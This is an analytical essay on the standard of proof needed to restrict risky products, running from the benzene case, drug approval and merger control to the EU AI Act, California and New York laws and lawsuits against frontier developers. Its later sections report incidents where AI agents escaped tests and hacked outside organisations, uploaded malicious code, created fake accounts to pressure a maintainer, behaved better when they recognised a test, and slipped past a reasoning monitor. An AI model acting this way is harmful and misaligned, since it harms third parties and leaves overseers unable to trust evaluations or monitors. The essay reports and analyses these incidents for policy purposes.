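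The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer plainly not significant, but wrote that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapour will be fatal. OSHA could set its threshold between these figures and did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm, but it had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion.

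An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most one in 2,000, far closer to Stevens's dangerous example than to his harmless one. OSHA might have won by calling that risk significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective level because nobody could measure the benefits precisely.

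The costs help explain the U.S. Supreme Court's concern. OSHA expected companies to invest $266 million and then spend about $34 million a year. If the new limit saved one life every three years, the yearly spending alone would come to about $100 million per life. Yet the Court did not go on to require a comparison of costs and benefits, and in 1981 it upheld a cotton dust limit that OSHA had set without one.

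*Ethyl* and the benzene case conflict less than they seem to. Both allow an agency to act when death or illness is unlikely for any one person, as long as the risk is significant. The EPA had made that finding and OSHA had not. The two cases' tests can give different results when scientists are unsure whether there is any risk. Suppose one chemical has a 60% chance of giving each worker a one-in-1,000 risk of fatal cancer, and a second has a 10% chance of giving each worker a one-in-50 risk. Otherwise, each is harmless. On a literal reading of Stevens's test, OSHA could restrict only the first, even though the second would on average kill more than three times as many people. The reasoning in *Ethyl* would support restricting both.

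Stevens reduced this problem by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, "risking error on the side of overprotection". OSHA could also require medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and lower the limit if the tests showed it was too high. But making the required finding of risk still takes time. At the hearing, Stevens had warned a lawyer, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result" (quoted in the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*). OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time after estimating the risk.

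### How far do American judges still defer?

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that judges still defer to an agency on policy choices Congress has delegated to it, asking whether the agency acted arbitrarily.

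When a harm is only predicted, judges decide how much risk the statute requires, while the agency has more freedom to judge whether the evidence shows that much risk. In *Ethyl*, the court gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm. An agency could not count on such deference today. But the majority also thought the EPA's reading was correct, and in 1977 Congress changed the wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

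A year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court called for "substantial judicial deference" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A lower court had faulted a federal board for approving a Utah railway without studying the environmental effects of other projects connected with the line. Bendisz (2026) observes that the emphasis on deference at first seems hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. According to the National Law Review, *Loper Bright* was about the meaning of a statute, while *Seven County* was about whether an agency had complied with one. Bolinder (2026) warns that some courts have merged these two issues, which could bring back deference on questions of law.

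*Seven County* is only indirect evidence of how judges would treat a ban, because the statute in that case requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to prevent them. The court there also deferred to a decision to let a project go ahead, whereas the court in *Ethyl* deferred to a restriction. Agencies can still lose under deferential review if they explain their decisions badly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably not explained whether the rule would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

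### Approval before sale

Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove a substance safe, but had not done so for workplace chemicals. Congress does require such proof for new drugs, which companies cannot sell in the United States until they have shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drugs are safe and effective.

The drug stays off the market if the evidence is inadequate, so its maker has a strong reason to pay for research. The benzene producers had the opposite incentive, because OSHA could not act without evidence of a significant risk.

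No maker can prove that a drug is completely safe. A drug that kills one in 1,000 patients has a 5% chance of causing no deaths in a trial of 3,000, but would kill 10,000 people if ten million took it. Regulators weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, and accept more danger from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

Much of the harm from waiting falls on patients who would have benefited from earlier treatment. American patients who couldn't join a trial had to wait about five years longer than European patients for Trilogy, the heart implant that Edwards tried to buy.

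Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what a trial might find. Suppose a new drug has an 80% chance of saving 500 lives a year and a 20% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed. A trial that reliably finds the defect would save 600 lives on average, but each year of waiting would lose an average of 400 lives that the drug could have saved. The trial therefore does more good than harm only if it takes less than 18 months.

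Regulators usually need new evidence before they can withdraw an approved product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00* states that regulators must reassess a medicine when new data raise doubts about its safety or effectiveness.

EU pesticide law also limits how long an approval lasts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025) explains that approval of an active substance normally runs for up to ten years, and that the Commission cannot extend it automatically while a renewal is pending. If extensions were automatic, a manufacturer could benefit from a slow review, because its product would stay on sale under a decade-old assessment.

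In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had unlawfully renewed its approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide that is highly toxic to bees. PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case, says in *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026) that the Commission had relied on protective measures that the EU's food safety agency had never validated. The Commission had been less cautious than its scientists advised, unlike the EU institutions in *Pfizer*, which had been more cautious and won. PAN Europe reads the ruling as requiring the Commission to have solid evidence that such measures will work before it departs from the agency's critical concerns.

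### Comparison with merger control

| Area of law | Who bears the burden | Probability required | Role of severity | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | The authority, though companies must prove cost savings | Harm more likely than not in the EU and Britain; a reasonable probability in the United States | Harm must be substantial, but greater harm does not lower the required probability | An American judge decides afresh; EU and British courts review the authority's decision |
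| EU precautionary principle | The authority, which needs a scientific risk assessment | More than conjecture, with no fixed figure | Severe or irreversible harm justifies acting on a smaller risk | Limited to manifest errors, with a check on the scientific basis |
| *Ethyl* | The agency | A significant risk, which can be well below one half | Greater harm lowers the required probability | Deferential, but with a careful look at the evidence |
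| Benzene case | The agency | More likely than not that a significant risk exists | Helps determine which risks are significant | Whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings |
| Approval before sale | The maker | No proof of harm needed; the maker must show that the product meets the legal test | Weighed against the product's benefits | Usually deferential to the regulator |

Merger control resembles drug approval in its timing, because companies must report large deals and wait before completing them. But when the evidence is unclear, a drug stays off the market, while a merger normally goes ahead, at least where the authority has to persuade a judge to block it.

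Base rates give some support to both rules. Most drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, so a regulator that assumes a new candidate is not ready will usually be right. Assuming that a merger should be blocked would usually be wrong, because the European Commission clears nearly all mergers without conditions. But that overall clearance rate does not show which assumption is right for unusually risky deals, such as a dominant company's purchases of close rivals.

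The laws also differ in how easily an authority can correct a mistaken intervention. The EU described its antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research, and a drug company that is refused approval can run another trial and apply again. Companies can seldom revive a blocked merger, because the target finds another buyer, changes its plans or runs out of money. This makes a wrongful prohibition more harmful and supports a higher standard of proof for blocking mergers. However, when the predicted harm is permanent, as with antibiotic resistance, health regulators have a stronger case than merger authorities for acting on a small probability. New competitors may eventually undo some of the damage from a bad merger.

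Reversing the burden of proof also works better when the company can produce the missing evidence. Birch can test its insulin pump on patients, but Alder cannot run a trial to find out whether Birch would have become a serious rival. A law that made Alder prove the purchase harmless would therefore often amount to a ban.

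## What must be shown before a government can restrict an AI model?

The developer of an AI model can test it before release, much as Birch can test its pump. Lawmakers could therefore make developers prove that their models are safe, as they do with drug makers. The European Union, California and New York have not done so. Their laws mostly require developers of frontier AI models to assess and report risks. It is less clear what a government would have to prove to keep a model off the market.

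Suppose a company wants to release a new model called Cedar. Outside experts test it and estimate a 10% chance that it will help someone carry out a biological attack that would otherwise have failed. Even if everybody accepts that estimate, an authority that had to show that harm was more likely than not could not act on it.

### Which models face the EU's strictest duties

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and matter because of the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A harm can be foreseeable without being probable, so the 10% estimate would not exclude Cedar from the definition. The first example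 in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) is a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

The European Commission does not have to prove that a model poses a systemic risk before the rules apply. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, it presumes that a model is among the most capable if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. *Article 52* lets the developer seek an exception for its model with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". If these leave the Commission in doubt, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk if it is equally capable.

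The EU's presumption resembles the structural presumption in American merger law. Both use something easy to measure as a rough sign of danger, and both put the burden of rebuttal on the company. But an American court can block a merger if the companies fail to rebut the presumption, whereas a developer that fails to rebut the EU's only takes on more duties. It must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A crude test is easier to justify here than it would be for a ban, because a developer whose model is wrongly classified spends time and money but can still offer the model.

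### What lets the Commission investigate

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose, but it does not need evidence of danger or even a suspicion that the developer has broken a rule.

The Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself. *Article 92* allows this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating systemic risks. Under *Article 90*, an official panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert if it has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk". The AI Office can investigate without an alert, so it doesn't have to meet the panel's modest standard of proof.

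Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests. A merger authority has no comparable way to test its forecast.

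### What lets the Commission restrict a model

*Article 93* lets the Commission make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to comply with certain duties. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The article states what evidence the Commission needs to use the second power but not the third, which is much more severe. Read literally, it would let the Commission ask for Cedar's withdrawal without first evaluating the model. A court would probably require more, because EU law obliges authorities to act proportionately. It would be strange if the Commission needed a substantiated concern to ask for better safeguards but could have the whole model withdrawn with less evidence.

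A concern can be "serious and substantiated" even if the harm is less likely than not. The phrase is closer to the "serious doubts" that let the Commission open an in-depth merger investigation than to the standard for blocking a deal. "Substantiated" describes the quality of the evidence, and "serious" could describe either the likelihood of the harm or its size. A well-supported estimate of a 10% chance of a biological attack would plausibly meet both requirements. The test also resembles the one in *Pfizer*, which allowed the EU to act on an uncertain risk but not on conjecture.

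The 2026 regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. They also require a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach before the developer has responded. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, but the regulation sets no such period for interim measures.

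Under the second condition, the Commission could not use this route if Cedar's developer had carried out every duty, however large the remaining risk. In practice, the Commission would probably argue that a 10% chance of an attack proves that the developer had not reduced the risk adequately. The dispute would then be about whether the developer had taken sufficient precautions, which is easier to examine than whether an attack would happen.

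A developer could also dispute the Commission's power to order that a model be kept off the market. The regulation relies on two articles of the AI Act that authorise the Commission to set the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and neither obviously authorises such an order. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers restrictions and that the regulation only provides for urgent cases. The developer's argument would still be a serious one, because the Court of Justice refused to let the Commission extend its merger powers to cover the Grail acquisition.

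### The 2026 amendments and the first cases

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that depends mainly on what people use a system for, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every change the Omnibus made and shows none in Articles 51, 52 and 91 to 93, so the evidence needed to investigate or restrict a general-purpose model stayed the same.

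The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests over the summer and hacked other organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it had sent only information requests, so it had not yet tested its power to restrict a model.

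The maximum fine for refusing a request to withdraw a model is 3% of a company's yearly sales, compared with 10% for completing a merger that the Commission has prohibited. A developer that expects to earn far more than the fine from its model might be tempted to refuse.

The Commission may also have difficulty showing that the Act covers the summer's incidents. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so the exclusion may apply. But a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be months before release, so at least some of the Act's duties apply to unreleased models. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk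 assessment during internal research. If the exclusion applies, the Commission can act against Cedar on the day of its release but has little power over what happens in the laboratory.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

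SB 53 lets each developer decide, in its own framework, how much risk is too much. If Cedar's developer had promised never to release a model with more than a 5% chance of enabling such an attack, releasing Cedar would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. Without such a promise, the developer could disclose the 10% estimate and release Cedar anyway. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, although a vague framework may alarm customers and investors.

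New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law, which reflects changes Hochul negotiated with the legislature, has no such ban.

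### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, contained a similar ban. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop them.

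No fixed probability makes a risk "unreasonable". American courts often judge whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose better safeguards would delay Cedar at a cost of $200 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 10% to 2%. They would prevent $400 million of expected harm, so releasing Cedar without them would be unreasonable. If they cut the chance only to 7%, they would prevent $150 million, and the developer could reasonably do without them. The attorney general would still have had to prove in court that the risk was, more likely than not, unreasonable, but not that a disaster was likely, a distinction the benzene case also made.

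Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof of past harm. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use the models in risky settings. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

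The objection about small models supports a broader law at least as well as a veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two decisions are consistent if he thought a rough measure was good enough for requiring reports but not for making developers liable for releasing a model. Supporters of SB 1047 can reply that its ban depended on the risk, and that the size threshold only determined who had to assess that risk.

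### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation.

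The accord creates no legally binding rules, so it sets no standard of proof and gives the government no power to stop a release. If an auditor concluded that Cedar was too dangerous, the company's board could hold it back, as it could have done without the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A court or legislature might still use the audits as evidence later.

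### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

With no federal law to enforce, opponents of frontier development have turned to older, more general laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) adds that they want to stop the companies from deploying new models.

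The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five:

- making AI systems that improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
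- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort.

To call a practice unlawful under this statute, the groups must show that it breaks some other law. That may be possible for hacking, but no statute forbids a company to develop AI that exceeds human abilities, so there they must rely on nuisance or unfairness. The companies may answer that California chose to require disclosure and rejected a ban. That would not be decisive, because the state's supreme court held in 1999 that a practice can be unfair even if the legislature has not prohibited it. The groups must also show that they have themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the disaster they are suing over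 has not happened.

How likely the harm must be depends on the stage of the case. To win a final order, the groups must show that their claims are more likely than not to be true, which is the ordinary civil standard. They would not have to prove that a catastrophe is probable if they could show that creating the risk is itself unreasonable. For a temporary order, a Californian judge weighs the groups' chance of winning at trial against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The greater the harm from waiting, the weaker the case can be, although it must have some chance of success. This test is closer to a balance of harms than anything in European merger control.

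The complaint emphasizes the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

Courts generally accept a company's own statements as evidence against it. These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how large it is. A chief executive who speaks in public may be seeking attention, investment or regulation, unlike someone writing an ordinary-course document. Altman spoke years before ChatGPT existed. Amodei's estimate is well below one half, and it covers the whole future of AI, not only what these five companies do.

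An order against five companies would remove only part of that risk. An order that removed all 25 percentage points would be worthwhile if a disaster were more than four times as bad as the halt. If other developers carried on and the risk fell only from 25% to 22%, the disaster would have to be more than 33 times as bad. The groups could reply that a disaster on the scale they describe would easily be that much worse. The judge would still need some evidence that the order would lower the risk at all, which Amodei's estimate does not provide.

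The groups have better evidence about hacking, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. But a judge could respond to those incidents by ordering safer testing, without stopping all development. By 13 November no company had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Florida's attorney general brought a narrower case first, suing OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, partly under the state's consumer protection law. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI, like Adobe when it dropped its purchase of Figma, changed its plans before any court had decided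 whether the forecast was right.

### Information, precautions and bans

These rules differ mainly in the measures they allow, and they generally require more proof for more severe ones. Article 93 is the exception, since it states no evidence requirement for withdrawing a model.

| Effect | Rule | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Requires information | AI Act, request for documents | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
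| Requires information | AI Act, evaluation of a model | The documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Requires information | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The model and its developer are large enough |
| Requires precautions | AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk |
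| Requires precautions | AI Act, request to reduce a risk | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| Requires precautions | SB 53, duty to follow the framework | The developer broke its own published rules |
| Requires precautions | White House accord | Nothing, because the promises are voluntary |
| Permits a ban | AI Act, restriction or withdrawal | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
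| Permits a ban | AI Act, interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Would have permitted a ban | SB 1047 (vetoed) | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Could lead to a ban | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | An unlawful or unfair practice, or a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |

Like merger law, the AI Act lets officials investigate on weak evidence and act once they know more. If the AI Office tested Cedar and confirmed the 10% estimate, the Commission could demand better safeguards and perhaps keep the model off the market. California can require Cedar's developer to report the same danger, but SB 53 gives state officials no power to delay the release.

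## Would the evidence on future AI harms satisfy a merger court?

No merger court will hear a case about future AI harms, but we can compare the evidence for them with what merger judges have accepted. The judge who stopped Edwards from buying JenaValve could point to a heart implant already on sale in Europe. The FTC's case against Meta's purchase of Within depended on an app that Meta had not built, and the FTC lost. Merger authorities and courts also tend to trust a company's internal documents more than what it wrote to persuade someone. The experts who gave Cedar a 10% chance of enabling a biological attack would have to explain in court where that figure came from.

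People fear that someone might use an AI model as a weapon, that a model might do damage nobody asked for, and that AI might put many people out of work. The evidence for these harms differs so much that a judge could reasonably accept one claim and reject the others.

### Help for someone building a biological weapon

In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model it developed, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to users it has vetted.

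A company writes a system card for publication, so it isn't an ordinary-course document. A judge would probably give more weight to the admission than to the reassurance. Even the admission supports only the first link in the theory of harm about Cedar, that the model gives real help.

An attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, but these can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. This would make a judge less willing to assume that a promised safeguard is working, though it does not show that any contractor wanted a weapon.

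The best evidence on whether the help matters comes from an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

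Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Other results lean slightly the other way. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

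Merger judges value comparisons like this one. Judge Boasberg relied partly on an experiment that paid people to use Meta's apps less. But if this trial were the only evidence, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. A government could not prove that AI helps novices, and a developer could not prove that AI gives them no meaningful help, since the trial cannot rule out that AI more than doubles their success rate.

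The trial is also a poor guide to Cedar because the researchers tested models from mid-2025. Judging Cedar by it would be like approving Birch's pump after testing an older one. In other ways, the trial could overstate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate skills rather than completing a whole project, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could make a weapon.

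### Models that attack outsiders

More direct evidence shows that models can do damage nobody asked for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model was asked to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine and wrongly told that it had no internet access. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

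Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of AISI's 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says this did no real-world harm.

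A merger judge would find this the most persuasive evidence about AI, because nobody has to predict that a model could attack outsiders without being told to. In the Grail case, the Fifth Circuit similarly relied on competition that was already under way, even though most of the products were unfinished.

The frequency of such attacks is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records where the company believed the model could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in five. Anthropic and AISI defined misconduct differently, but the size of the gap also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. Anthropic's lawyers would cite the first figure and a government's lawyers the second, much as the two sides in a merger case would argue over the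 base rate for killer acquisitions.

The companies' explanations also need checking. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. It later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account.

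AISI's researchers found the same pattern. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results, so a government could not treat it as one developer's mistake.

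Anthropic replies that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running. It found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A judge would therefore have good evidence that models can attack outsiders, but much weaker evidence that all the safeguards would fail during an attack serious enough to cause a catastrophe.

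### Tests that the model may recognise

A developer can also argue that its newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

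The disagreement matters because passing a test can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always behave well when they do. They then pass 60% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

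Nobody knows the right figures for real models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

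AISI has said that growing awareness of this kind is a reason to interpret its results cautiously. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* added that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Failing a test is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Merger authorities have a milder version of this problem. Officials reviewing Alder's purchase of Birch would learn little about Alder's later prices if it kept prices low during the review, but they would learn a lot if it raised them.

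### The developer's case for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what people intend) is low. It claims that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company had rated the risk "very low" in February, so raising the rating to low is another admission against its interest.

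In *Tetra Laval*, the merger would have done harm only if several uncertain steps all happened. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to argue for safety, since several protections would have to fail before a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss it. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 1%. But a model that could act covertly would be more likely both to have such a flaw and to evade monitoring. If there is a 10% chance that the model can act covertly, and each probability rises to 50% if it can, the combined risk is nearly 3%, even though the overall probability of each is still 10%.

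Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert abilities were wrong, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts much of what the company says about its current models, but asks how sure it can be that it would notice dangerous behaviour. Anthropic discovered its first three break-ins only by searching old records after events at OpenAI.

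In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

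Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and the other had never answered directly.

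Employees were told at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, so a merger judge would probably treat it more like evidence prepared for a trial than like an ordinary-course document. An answer of "below 50%" would also be of little use if the threshold for intervention were 5% rather than more likely than not, because it could come from an employee who thought the chance was 1% or from one who thought it was 49%.

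### Lost jobs and expert forecasts

Claims that AI will put many people out of work depend partly on how capable it becomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. It asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050.

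Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40% chance that such AI will exist by 2050. A judge applying a more-likely-than-not standard would have to find that insufficient, but a government planning for the 2040s could hardly ignore it.

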